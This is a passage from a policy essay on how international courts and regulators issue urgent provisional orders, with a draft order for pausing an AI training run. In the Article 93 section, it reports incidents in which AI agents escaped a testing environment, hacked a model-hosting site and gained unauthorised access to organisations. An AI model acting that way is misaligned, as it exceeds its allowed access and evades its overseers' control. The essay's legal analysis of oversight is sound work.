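
ITLOS is more consistent, usually taking about a month. It can also shorten or skip the hearing, and its judges can meet by video.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has a still faster procedure for ships. When a country detains a foreign vessel and its crew over fishing or pollution offences, the ship's home state can ask the tribunal to order their release on payment of a bond. In the tribunal's first case, St Vincent and the Grenadines sued Guinea over an oil tanker, the *Saiga*. ITLOS's *Digest of Jurisprudence* (2016) records that the application arrived on 13 November 1997 and that the tribunal's president set a hearing date the same day. The tribunal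 heard the case on 27 and 28 November and gave its judgment on 4 December, 21 days after the application.

This was a final judgment on releasing the ship, not a provisional measure. The tribunal's current rules require a hearing in such cases within about 15 days and a judgment within 14 days of the hearing's end. Judges can meet these deadlines because the disputes are narrow and much alike. An AI treaty could set similar deadlines for a narrow question, such as whether a developer may publish a particular set of weights next week. Such deadlines would be harder to set for the broader question of whether a model is safe.

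### The duty judge and the flight to Rwanda

The European Court of Human Rights is by far the fastest of these courts. Judges take turns handling urgent requests, and a single judge can decide within hours from written submissions alone.

In June 2022 Britain was preparing to fly a group of asylum seekers to Rwanda, which had agreed to take them and consider their claims. One of them, an Iraqi known as K.N., asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop his removal after British judges had refused to. The court received his request on 13 June and granted it on 14 June, hours before the flight was due to leave. It told Britain not to remove him until three weeks after the British courts had finally decided whether the policy was lawful. The remaining passengers won last-minute reprieves from the same court or from British judges, and the plane never took off. The following year Britain's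 Supreme Court held that the policy was unlawful because Rwanda was not a safe place to send asylum seekers.

British ministers were furious that an unnamed foreign judge had overruled their courts late in the day without a hearing. The complaint was partly justified, and the European court has since agreed to name the judges who make these decisions.

A duty judge might work for AI if the order did very little, such as forbidding a release for 72 hours while a larger panel looked at the evidence. A mistaken order of that length would do the developer little harm. One judge stopping a three-month training run overnight would be much harder to accept. The judge in Strasbourg could also rely on years of decisions about whether particular countries were safe for asylum seekers, and no comparable body of decisions exists for AI models.

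### Regulators against chatbots, feeds and adverts

National and European regulators have more experience than international courts in stopping software quickly. They issue many of their orders under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large online platforms to control the risks they create.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and did not check users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone under an emergency rule. OpenAI cut off Italian users almost immediately. The authority then published conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with an age check and clearer privacy information.

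The authority's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was quicker and achieved less. The authority sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025 and issued the order on 30 January, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people in Italy could still reach the website. The order also came too late to stop people from running DeepSeek's R1 model without the company's help, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights on 20 January.

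The GDPR also has a two-stage emergency procedure for issuing bans that resemble a pause order. A national authority can impose a ban on its own territory for up to three months, then ask the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, for a lasting decision. In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, temporarily banned Meta from using people's online behaviour to target adverts at them. Norway referred the case to the board on 26 September, and on 27 October the board issued an urgent binding decision that extended the ban across the European Economic Area. This second stage alone took 31 days, about as long as an ITLOS order.

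The European Commission has sometimes succeeded by only threatening to issue an order. In April 2024 TikTok was offering people in France and Spain rewards for watching videos on its TikTok Lite app. The Commission feared that this would be addictive, especially for children. On 22 April it gave TikTok two days to explain why the Commission should not order the rewards suspended, and TikTok suspended them on 24 April. TikTok also promised to withdraw the rewards permanently, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August.

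Two cases from 2024 came closer to AI training. Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI, and Meta switched off some AI features in Brazil while it negotiated with the authority. In Ireland, the data protection commissioner asked the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. In both cases the authority restricted the data that the company could use but did not stop its computers, so the company could continue training on other data.

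In January 2026 Grok faced complaints again, this time for making sexual images of real people without their consent. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reported that Indonesia announced a temporary restriction on 10 January. Malaysia followed that weekend, and the two countries were the first in the world to block Grok, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines also blocked it. All three had restored access by 26 January, after X agreed to safety measures, according to *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (ContentAsia, 2026).

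That same day the European Commission opened a formal investigation (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026).

| Action | Legal basis | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
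| Italy and ChatGPT, March 2023 | GDPR | OpenAI blocked Italian users | Service back after 29 days, with changes |
| Norway and Meta's adverts, July 2023 | GDPR emergency procedure | Meta fought the ban in court, then offered a paid version | Europe-wide ban in October |
| EU and TikTok Lite, April 2024 | DSA | TikTok suspended rewards in two days | Permanent withdrawal in August |
| Brazil and Meta's AI training, July 2024 | Brazilian data law | Meta switched off some AI features | Ban lifted in August, with conditions |
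| Ireland and Grok's training, August 2024 | Irish data law | X suspended use of the posts | Permanent promise in September |
| Italy and DeepSeek, January 2025 | GDPR | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied | App gone from stores, weights still public |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Grok, January 2026 | National rules on online content | X agreed to safety measures | Access back in about two weeks |

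The ordinary process is far slower than using emergency powers. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023. It fined X almost two years later, on 5 December 2025 (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

### Why companies gave way so quickly

These companies wanted to keep doing business where the orders applied, and the regulators could fine them or block their services. They also gave up little by obeying. OpenAI lost Italian users for a month but kept its model and every other market, and TikTok withdrew a rewards scheme it had just launched. In most of these cases, the company could expect to restore the service once it had fixed the problem, or at least appeared to.

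OpenAI's quick response in Italy is weak evidence of how it would respond to an order to pause its main training run. It would have to stop the run worldwide, because pausing in one country makes no difference if the same run continues in another, and it might lose its lead over its rivals. The response in Italy is even weaker evidence of how the United States would respond to a pause order. A government doesn't need anybody's permission to operate in its own territory. It may also regard its leading AI company as a military asset, and might resist partly to avoid looking weak.

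The cases show that a company can carry out an order quickly once it decides to, or once its own government forces it to. Under an international pause order, the decision in The Hague and the argument in the host country's capital would probably each take longer than stopping the computers.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the closest thing to a pause power over advanced AI that any regulator in Europe now has. *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" measures from the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

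The word "request" understates the Commission's power, much as "indicate" did the ICJ's. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence from demands for documents to evaluations of the model and then to the requested measures. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises from that dialogue binding.

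In an emergency, the Commission could in principle take only days to ask a company to withdraw a model. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 does not require the Commission to evaluate a model before restricting it. The Act normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment on a proposed measure, but it makes an exception for urgent cases.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

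Two incidents that summer were an early test of the powers. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

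On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026) considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. But by mid-October, eleven weeks after the talks became public, the cases had not gone beyond questions and documents. By early December the Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93.

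This restraint may have been sensible, since nobody has shown that withdrawing either company's models from Europe would have made people safer. The Act also may not apply. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think its research exemption puts testing out of reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The Commission might therefore learn about a dangerous training run and still be unable to stop it. Its clearest power under the Act is to keep the finished model out of the European market, even if the developer is American or Chinese, but the developer could still use the model at home.

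### How long training takes, and how long copying takes

The research group Epoch AI has collected training times for well-known models, including 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. These models came out between March 2023 and February 2025, and the newest entry in the collection is from July 2025, so current runs may be longer or shorter. Epoch AI separately found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected them to stop growing at around nine months, perhaps in 2027, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and finish sooner.

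Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, somebody is equally likely to notice the danger on any day, and a state files a request immediately. A court that takes 28 days will rule before the run ends if the warning comes in the first 62 days, which is a 69 per cent chance. The chance falls to 19 per cent if the court takes 73 days, as it did for The Gambia, and rises to 99 per cent if it takes one day. If runs grow to nine months, a court that takes 28 days would have about a 90 per cent chance of ruling in time.

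These percentages are too optimistic. A half-trained model is less capable than a finished one, so alarming results are more likely near the end of training. States also need time to prepare a case. And Epoch's collection leaves out the shorter rounds of further training that can give an existing model new abilities.

Copying a model takes hours or minutes. Llama 3.1-405B consists of about 405 billion numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection that carries one gigabit a second could copy them in 1.8 hours, and one ten times faster could do it in 11 minutes. Meta took 89 days to train the model. If a developer publishes a model's files, the first downloaders can have complete copies the same day.

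There may be little warning before a model's weights become public. Meta began sharing the weights of an earlier model, the first LLaMA, with approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later, somebody posted a link that let anyone download them. ITLOS would barely have had time to schedule a hearing in that week.

### What a 28-day procedure could catch

A month-long procedure would work best against a long training run that gives an early warning. It could also work against a release announced well in advance, but developers often give little or no notice. A treaty could fix this by requiring, say, 45 days' notice before anybody publishes the weights of a very capable model. The ICJ's speed in the execution cases suggests that a known date helps judges as well as applicants.

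A month could also be enough for dangers that spread gradually from one developer to others. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in October 2026 the best model with published weights had hacking abilities that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. When a closed model becomes alarmingly good at hacking, governments may have about half a year before anyone can download something similar. That is several times longer than a court might need to decide a request. But the applicant would have to say which developer was about to publish such a model, and might not know until a few weeks before publication.

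A 28-day procedure would be too slow for a theft of weights, a surprise release, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even a duty judge would probably act too late in most of these cases, because the damage could be done before a lawyer finished writing the request. An order could still cut off access to a hosted model afterwards, or stop the developer from making the next version, which might be worth doing even if the first had escaped.

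## What an order requires and when it ends

Provisional measures usually contain several instructions, and judges do not have to use the wording that the applicant requested. Past orders mostly combine five kinds of instruction:

- Stop an activity. In 2022 the ICJ told Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine.
- Start nothing new. In 2015 a chamber of ITLOS barred Ghana from new drilling in waters that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed, but let existing oil work continue.
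- Preserve evidence. In January 2024 the ICJ told Israel to prevent the destruction of evidence about alleged genocide in Gaza, as Polzin recounts in *Did the ICJ Act Ultra Vires?* (2025).
- Avoid making the dispute worse. Courts usually address this instruction to both sides.
- Report back. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had a month to do so. Myanmar had four months for its first report on protecting the Rohingya, by which time a 90-day training run would be over.

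### Ghana's old wells and new wells

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had no treaty fixing their sea border. According to Ghana, both countries had granted oil licences up to the same line since the 1960s, until Côte d'Ivoire claimed a line further east in 2009. By then Ghana had licensed fields in the disputed waters, and it said companies had invested billions of dollars there. The most important were the TEN fields, which the British company Tullow Oil was developing.

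On 27 February 2015, Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of five judges to suspend all oil exploration and production in the area it disputed with Ghana. It argued that drilling is irreversible because the rock cannot be restored. It also feared that oil companies would learn what lay under the seabed and use that knowledge in later negotiations with it. Ghana replied that damages and a handover of the data could make up for any harm.

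The chamber ruled unanimously 57 days later, for reasons summarised in ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015). Drilling permanently changes the seabed, and no payment could restore it, which favoured a ban. But halting work on existing wells would cause Ghana and its licensees considerable financial loss, and neglected equipment could deteriorate and pollute the sea. The chamber therefore let work on existing wells continue but told Ghana to ensure "no new drilling either by Ghana or under its control". Ghana also had to monitor all the work closely and keep unpublished exploration data from being used against Côte d'Ivoire. Bankes, in *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures with Respect to Oil and Gas*, points out that Ghana could still collect more data, for instance by seismic surveys.

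Most of the project went ahead, but later wells had to wait. Tullow Oil's *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire maritime boundary arbitration update April 2015* (2015) reported that the TEN development was more than 55 per cent complete and that the company had already drilled all ten wells it needed to start production. OE Digital's *TEN development drilling to resume in 2018* (2017) reported that the fields produced about 60,000 barrels a day in the third quarter of 2017, below the production ship's capacity of 80,000.

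The two governments then disagreed about what "new" meant. In July and August 2015, a rig spent 24 days drilling nearly 1,400 metres deeper in a well called Nt07. Côte d'Ivoire called this new drilling because nobody was drilling through that rock on the day of the order. Ghana said the well was old. Two years after the drilling, the chamber agreed with Ghana in ITLOS's *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2017). It also found that Ghana had only ever worked in waters that belonged to Ghana. The order had therefore kept Ghana from drilling new wells for 29 months in an area that was largely its own.

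The chamber's reasons for sparing existing work apply only weakly to a training run, because idle chips do not cause pollution and the developer can resume from a checkpoint. The compromise suits deployment better, since a court could let existing AI services continue and forbid new ones. But it also rewards whoever moves quickly. Côte d'Ivoire had objected since 2009, and by the time it asked for an order, the ten wells had already been drilled. A developer that expected an order might similarly rush a launch so that it could show the judges how many customers depended on the model.

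### One clear order and one ambiguous order

In *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), the ICJ ordered Russia to "immediately suspend the military operations that it commenced on 24 February ..." in Ukraine and to ensure that armed groups it directed or supported did nothing to further them. Both measures passed by thirteen votes to two. The judges unanimously ordered both countries not to aggravate the dispute, but declined without explanation to make Russia report regularly on what it had done.

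Leiden Law Blog's *International Court of Justice Orders Russia to Immediately Suspend Military Operations* (2022) notes that the order was broader and less qualified than Ukraine's request. Ukraine had asked the court to order Russia to suspend operations whose stated purpose was to prevent or punish genocide. Russia might have escaped an order in those words by announcing a different purpose. The court's order instead identified the operations by their start date and place, which are much harder to dispute.

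The Rafah order of May 2024 was less clear. South Africa wanted Israel to stop its military operations and withdraw from the whole of Gaza. By thirteen votes to two, the ICJ (2024) ordered Israel to "immediately halt its military offensive, and any other action in the Rafah Governorate", followed by a clause about inflicting conditions of life that could physically destroy the Palestinians in Gaza as a group. If that clause applies only to the "other action", Israel had to stop the whole offensive in Rafah. If it also applies to the "offensive", Israel could continue operations that did not create such conditions.

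The judges disagreed about how to read the measure. BBC's *What does the ICJ's ruling on Israel's Rafah offensive mean?* counted five who published their views, three of whom had voted for it. According to Polzin, Dire Tladi read the measure broadly and four others, including both dissenters, read it narrowly. One of the four, Bogdan Aurescu, had voted for the measure but called it "somehow unclear", according to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2024). Just Security's *Halt* preferred the broad reading and argued that the ambiguity made no practical difference. That is reasonable if the offensive was already creating the forbidden conditions, but Israel denied that it was.

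In *ICJ ruling on Rafah operation*, Shamir-Borer thought the ICJ judges had chosen vague words to win broad support among themselves. Judges ruling on an AI model would be under the same pressure, since some would want to halt the whole training run and others only its most dangerous parts. If they compromised by ordering a developer to stop "training which may create a risk of catastrophe", the developer would say its training created no such risk and carry on. They would do better to compromise on how long the order lasts and keep the instruction clear.

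### A draft order for a training run

An order against Japan in the imaginary case brought by Canada might contain these clauses:

1. Within 24 hours, Japan shall ensure that the developer stops the training run named in the annex. Nobody shall train the model further, in any place.
2. The developer shall save a final checkpoint and give the court a digital fingerprint of it.
3. The developer shall keep all copies of the weights on machines named in the annex, and shall not publish, sell or transfer them.
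4. Nobody shall use the model inside or outside the company, except under clause 6.
5. The developer shall keep its training code, data records, test results, internal messages about safety, and logs of who used the model and how.
6. Testers whom the court approves may examine the model on the named machines.
7. Services that run on the developer's other models may continue.
8. Japan shall report within 72 hours and then every week. The order ends after 30 days unless the court renews it.

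Clause 1 is technically easy to carry out. An engineer cancels the job in the software that assigns work to the chips, ideally just after the job has saved a checkpoint. Developers also have plenty of practice restarting runs. While training Llama 3.1-405B, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, most of them unplanned.

The hard part is defining the run. If the order named only "the current training run", the developer could start a shorter round of training on the latest checkpoint and call it something else. That would lead to the same argument as the extra 1,400 metres in Nt07. A better definition of training is any computation that changes the model's weights. The clause should also cover subsidiaries and the cloud companies that rent out the chips, as the order against Russia covered armed groups that Russia supported.

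The final checkpoint in clause 2 protects the developer by letting it resume training from the same point if the court lifts the order. Besides the weights themselves, a common training method stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that guide its next adjustment, which can make the full checkpoint six or seven times as large as the weights alone. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code, so Canada could later confirm that nobody had altered the sealed checkpoint. Canada could not use it to detect a second copy on which training had continued, so outsiders would need other ways to check for that.

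A court's first order, at least, should not require the developer to delete the model, though a frightened applicant might prefer that. Deletion would destroy the main evidence and, if the danger proved imaginary, waste months of the developer's work.

Under clause 3, the developer would gather the copies of the model. A long training run leaves many checkpoints, some on backup systems or on machines that researchers use for experiments. The developer could keep two copies in different places in case of fire, disconnect both from the internet, and require two people to approve any access.

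A developer would probably resist clause 4 most, because it bans internal use, which the public never sees. The ban matters because a model can write code or attack a network from inside the company just as it can from outside. Engineers would also have to stop any copies already working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The developer might also have saved thousands of the model's answers, which it could use to train another model without running the frozen one, so the court should explicitly forbid such training.

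Many companies delete records automatically to save storage space or protect privacy, and clause 5 mostly requires the developer to switch this off. Without the records, the judges may never learn whether the developer ignored a warning.

Clause 6 allows testing during the pause to find out whether the danger is real. Testers sometimes have to train a copy of the model a little to see what an attacker could do with it if the safeguards were removed. Clause 1 would forbid this, so the court would have to make an exception and specify what happens to the retrained copies. Because Canada may have an AI industry of its own, the court should also bar the testers from passing on the developer's secrets, much as the ITLOS chamber restricted the use of Ghana's exploration data.

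### What the developer can undo

The clauses differ greatly in how much they cost to reverse.

| Step | Reversing it later |
|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Resume from the checkpoint, having lost chip time and perhaps a lead |
| Hold back a release | Publish the same files later |
| Withdraw a model that runs on the developer's servers | Switch it on again, though some customers may have left |
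| Delete every checkpoint | Train again from the start, over weeks or months |
| Publish the weights | Impossible |

If the judges could agree on only one clause, they should usually choose the ban on publishing or transferring the weights. It burdens the developer relatively little and, if it comes before release, prevents the one step that nobody can reverse. But if a model is dangerous while still inside the company, only the halt and the freeze on internal use would help.

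### Services that people depend on

In the imaginary case, nobody outside the company uses the unfinished model, so a halt would not interrupt any public service. The order should still name the training run and the model rather than the building, because a data centre may train one model while it runs others for hospitals and banks, and cutting the power would stop them all.

An order against a model already in use would be harder to write. The developer could often move customers back to the previous model within a few days, but some would get worse answers, and some software built around the newer model would stop working properly. If the fear was that people would use the model to make biological weapons, the court could first order the developer to block only requests about dangerous biology. Users might find a way around the block, and it would do little about a model that might escape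 human control.

Some customers may use a model to prevent harm. If a company relies on it to find security holes in widely used software, losing access overnight would leave that software less safe. The ITLOS chamber had a similar worry about neglected oil equipment, and a court could likewise let named users keep using the model for a limited time.

But every exception leaves the model running somewhere, and the developer would be tempted to describe all its customers as essential. It seems fair to make the developer's government show what harm an interruption would cause and why an older model would not be enough. Ghana met roughly this test in 2015, when it was allowed to continue work on the existing wells because it could point to particular losses from stopping.

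### Changing an order

Under Rule 76, the ICJ can revoke or modify provisional measures at any time before final judgment, at a party's request or on its own initiative. The court first decides whether the situation has changed since its last order and then whether the change justifies a different one. New or stricter measures must also meet the usual conditions, such as urgency.

South Africa returned to the ICJ to request the Rafah order three days after Israel began its ground offensive there. Israel denied that the situation had changed. The court noted that the offensive had displaced about 800,000 people by 18 May and that the court's existing measures did not fully deal with the consequences (ICJ, 2024).

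Japan could use the same rule to ask the court to lift the order early if the testers found nothing alarming. Canada might object that the model itself had not changed, only what people knew about it. The court would probably reject such a literal reading, but an AI treaty could avoid the argument by letting judges reconsider the order whenever important new evidence appears.

### Whether the order against Russia lapsed

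ICJ orders normally last until the final judgment, or until the court throws out the case. In February 2024, in Ukraine's case against Russia, the court held that it had the power to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether Russia's use of force broke the Genocide Convention. The case therefore continued without the claim behind the court's order that Russia suspend the fighting. The judges did not say what this meant for the order.

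Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland and Slovenia, which had joined the case to give their views, argued in a joint declaration that such measures bind until the court revokes them or gives its final decision on the merits. The order's wording supports this, because the court told Russia to suspend its operations "pending the final decision in the case". The court had not yet made that decision, nor had it used its power to revoke the order.

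Johannes Tropper reaches the opposite conclusion in *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024). He argues that the order protected a right that was plausible under the Genocide Convention, and that after the 2024 judgment this right existed only under general international law. He thinks the court's silence proves little, because it announced the end of some earlier orders but not others. In his view, the instruction not to aggravate the dispute probably survived. His argument about the suspension seems slightly stronger to the extent that a court should not keep enforcing a claim it cannot decide, but lawyers should not have to guess whether an order to stop a war is still in force.

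Even if the order lapsed, it lapsed only from the date of the judgment. Russia had a duty to obey it for almost two years, and the court could still find that Russia broke that duty. Tropper doubts the judges will be eager to do so, since they have in effect admitted that they never had jurisdiction over that part of the case. After dismissing a whole case, the court has never ruled that a state disobeyed an earlier order in it.

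A developer in the same position might restart a training run the day after a judgment like this one. Its government would say the order had ended, and the applicant would say the restart was illegal. An AI order should therefore state whether it still applies if the court drops part of the case, or require written notice from the court before anyone resumes training.

### Who pays for an order that was not needed

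Ghana won its case, but the 2017 judgment awarded it nothing for the 29 months in which it could not drill new wells. No rule of the ICJ or ITLOS clearly entitles a state in that position to compensation. National courts often provide for compensation in advance. English judges normally require an applicant to promise to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be unjustified, and American federal courts generally require a deposit or bond.

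States have tried to bring this practice into international cases. When Finland asked the ICJ in 1991 to stop the bridge over the Great Belt, Denmark asked the court to make Finland promise compensation if it got the order but then lost the case. The ICJ refused the order, so it didn't have to rule on Denmark's request. Poland's demand for security in the logging case failed because the EU could obviously afford to pay.

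The drilling ban also led to a dispute between Tullow and Seadrill, which had hired out a rig to Tullow until June 2018. Tullow ended the contract in December 2016, relying on a clause that excused it if the government imposed a drilling moratorium. It lost in Judiciary of England and Wales' *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (2018) because the moratorium was only one of two things that stopped Tullow from drilling as planned. Ghana had also refused permission to drill in a field that the order did not affect. The judge also found that Tullow could have used the rig on other wells, even if they were less profitable. CMS Law-Now's *Oil gas drilling down into termination for force majeure* (2018) says Tullow owed about $254 million. Haynes Boone's *Risky business English court rejects force majeure claim in offshore drilling contract*, from the firm that acted for Seadrill,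 gives $273 million plus interest and legal costs.

The ITLOS order didn't cause all of that cost, given what the judge found about the other wells. But a developer could easily end up in a similar dispute. If it rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, its rent would be $4.8 million a day. Its contracts may not excuse it from paying during a pause, especially if it could have used the chips for something else.

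There are good reasons to compensate a developer when a pause turns out to be unnecessary. Compensation reduces what the developer loses by obeying, and it spreads the cost of a precaution meant to benefit everybody. Making the applicant pay would deter poor countries from requesting pauses, much as fines for failed requests would. An AI treaty could instead cover direct costs, such as idle chips, from a fund that all large developers pay into. It should probably exclude the value of a lost lead over competitors, which nobody can measure reliably.

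The treaty would also have to define an unnecessary pause. A court may sensibly halt a training run that later proves harmless, just as the ITLOS chamber's 2015 order was not a mistake merely because Ghana later won. The treaty could provide compensation even when no one was at fault.

### A fixed end or an open one

An ICJ case takes about four years. An order that halted a training run for that long would in effect cancel the run, because the model would be obsolete by then. This is a strong reason to give a pause a fixed end date.

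If a pause order expires automatically, the applicant has to return with better evidence to extend it, whereas an open-ended order lasts until the host government persuades the judges to lift it. The choice matters most in a body where one member can block a decision. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. If pauses under such a treaty expired unless both countries renewed them, the United States could end a pause on an American training run by withholding its vote. China could keep the run stopped indefinitely if both countries had to agree to lift the pause. A majority vote among more countries would reduce both problems, though neither government is likely to accept one.

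Expiry also gives a developer a reason to stall. It could dispute the choice of testers for three weeks, give them access for the last few days, and then point out that they had found nothing. The court could prevent this by starting the 30 days only when the testers have full access, and pausing the count whenever they lose it. The host government would want some protection in return, such as a final date on which the order ends unless the developer has obstructed the tests.

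The clauses of an order can end at different times. Halting training is expensive, so thirty days might be right for that clause, while the ban on publishing the weights costs much less and could last six months. The court could first let the developer resume training under monitoring, then use the model internally, and then offer it to customers from its own servers. The publication ban should end last, because until the weights are published, the developer can still switch the model off if an earlier step turns out to be a mistake.

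## How often states have obeyed

Judges depend on governments to carry out provisional measures, which "cannot be enforced, but only complied with", as Lando puts it. States have complied with roughly half of the measures the ICJ has issued since it declared them binding in 2001. The orders they disobeyed include those about the war in Ukraine.

### The record at the International Court of Justice

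States have a fairly good record of obeying final judgments. Constanze Schulte found in a 2004 book that states had openly and wilfully disregarded judgments in only four cases, but that the record for provisional measures was "far from satisfactory" (both findings quoted in Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, 2025).

The International Court of Justice issued few interim orders before 2001, and only ten in its first fifty years. Iran rejected one about a British oil company in 1951 and another about American hostages in 1979. In 1972 Iceland kept trying to exclude British and German trawlers from waters it claimed, despite an order not to. But these failures came before the court ruled in LaGrand (2001) that such orders are binding, so they are a poor guide to how states treat orders they know they must obey.

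In 2023 the American lawyer Matei Alexianu put compliance at around 50 per cent and falling as the court took on more controversial cases, although the LaGrand judgment might have been expected to improve it. Beamguard and Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) also give about 50 per cent for the period since 2001. They add little support to his estimate, because neither breaks the figure down and both may be repeating his count.

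Vosloo compiled a dataset at Leiden University for *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024), which studies whether the LaGrand judgment affected compliance. It records how states responded to orders from May 1947 to the end of 2023, so other researchers can use it to check the 50 per cent figure. The dataset ends 26 days before the first order against Israel over Gaza.

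The gap between judgments and orders may have narrowed, because compliance with judgments seems to have fallen too. Garay and colleagues cite a study by Colter Paulson, which found that states fully complied with 80 per cent of decisions between 1946 and 1987, but 60 per cent between 1987 and 2004. In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb looked at 20 final judgments from about the last decade. States fully complied with five, partly complied with four and did not comply with four. Another five required nothing of any state.

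Webb uses Paulson's definition of compliance, under which a state complies if it accepts the judgment as final and reasonably performs its obligations in good faith. That definition allows for delay. El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border in 2006, fourteen years after the judgment that drew it. Delay matters much more with provisional measures. A state that waits until day 91 to obey an order to halt a 90-day training run has not usefully complied, because the run is already over.

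States are much better at obeying orders to report on their compliance. According to Völkerrechtsblog, every state that the ICJ has ordered to do so has sent a report. But reporting is easy, and it doesn't show that a state has obeyed the rest of an order. Myanmar filed twelve reports about protecting the Rohingya while attacks on them continued. The 100 per cent rate also excludes Russia, the state most likely to have lowered it, because the court did not require Russia to report regularly on its compliance with the court's 2022 order. Gapsa (2022) suggests that the judges may have expected Russia to disobey.

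### Eleven orders and what happened

The orders in this table show the range of responses. They are not a random sample, so nobody should calculate a rate from them.

| Order | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso and Mali, 1986 | Withdraw troops from a disputed border | Both agreed to withdraw within days, after neighbouring states mediated |
| United States, 2003 | Not execute three Mexicans before the judgment | All three were alive at the judgment |
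| United States, 2008 | Not execute five Mexicans before the judgment | Texas executed one within three weeks |
| Nicaragua, 2011 | Keep its personnel out of a disputed wetland | Nicaragua dug two new channels there |
| Cambodia and Thailand, 2011 | Withdraw troops from around a temple | Both did, a year later |
| Australia, 2014 | Keep documents seized from East Timor's lawyer sealed | Australia kept them sealed and later returned them |
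| Pakistan, 2017 | Not execute an Indian prisoner before the judgment | He was alive at the judgment |
| Myanmar, 2020 | Prevent genocide of the Rohingya | Myanmar issued directives and filed reports, but attacks continued |
| Russia, 2022 | Suspend its invasion of Ukraine | Russia refused |
| Azerbaijan, February 2023 | Let traffic through to Nagorno-Karabakh | The blockade continued |
| Venezuela, 2025 | Hold no elections in territory that Guyana administers | Venezuela elected a governor for it, using polling stations elsewhere |

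Russia openly refused to comply. The Kremlin's spokesman said the country could not take the decision into account because Russia had not consented to it. In the Azerbaijani case, *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian, 2023) found the situation unchanged 43 days after the order. Azerbaijan took the whole region by force in September 2023, and nearly all the Armenians living there fled.

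In December 2023, the court ordered Venezuela not to change the situation in the disputed territory. Two days later, Venezuela held a referendum on making the territory a Venezuelan state. When the court issued a second order in May 2025, Venezuela "categorically" rejected it (Magliveras 2025). Magliveras concludes from the case that the judges will not look into an apparent breach on their own initiative. A state that quietly restarted a training run might therefore face no finding unless another state complained.

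### Two seizures of ships by Russia

At the law of the sea tribunal, two orders against Russia show how hard it can be to say whether a state has obeyed.

In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, and arrested the 30 people on board after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. The Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to order their release. Russia rejected the tribunal's authority, and ITLOS's *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case (Kingdom of the Netherlands v. Russian Federation)* records that Russia did not take part in the hearing. On 22 November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone detained once the Netherlands had posted a €3.6 million bond, according to the American Society of International Law.

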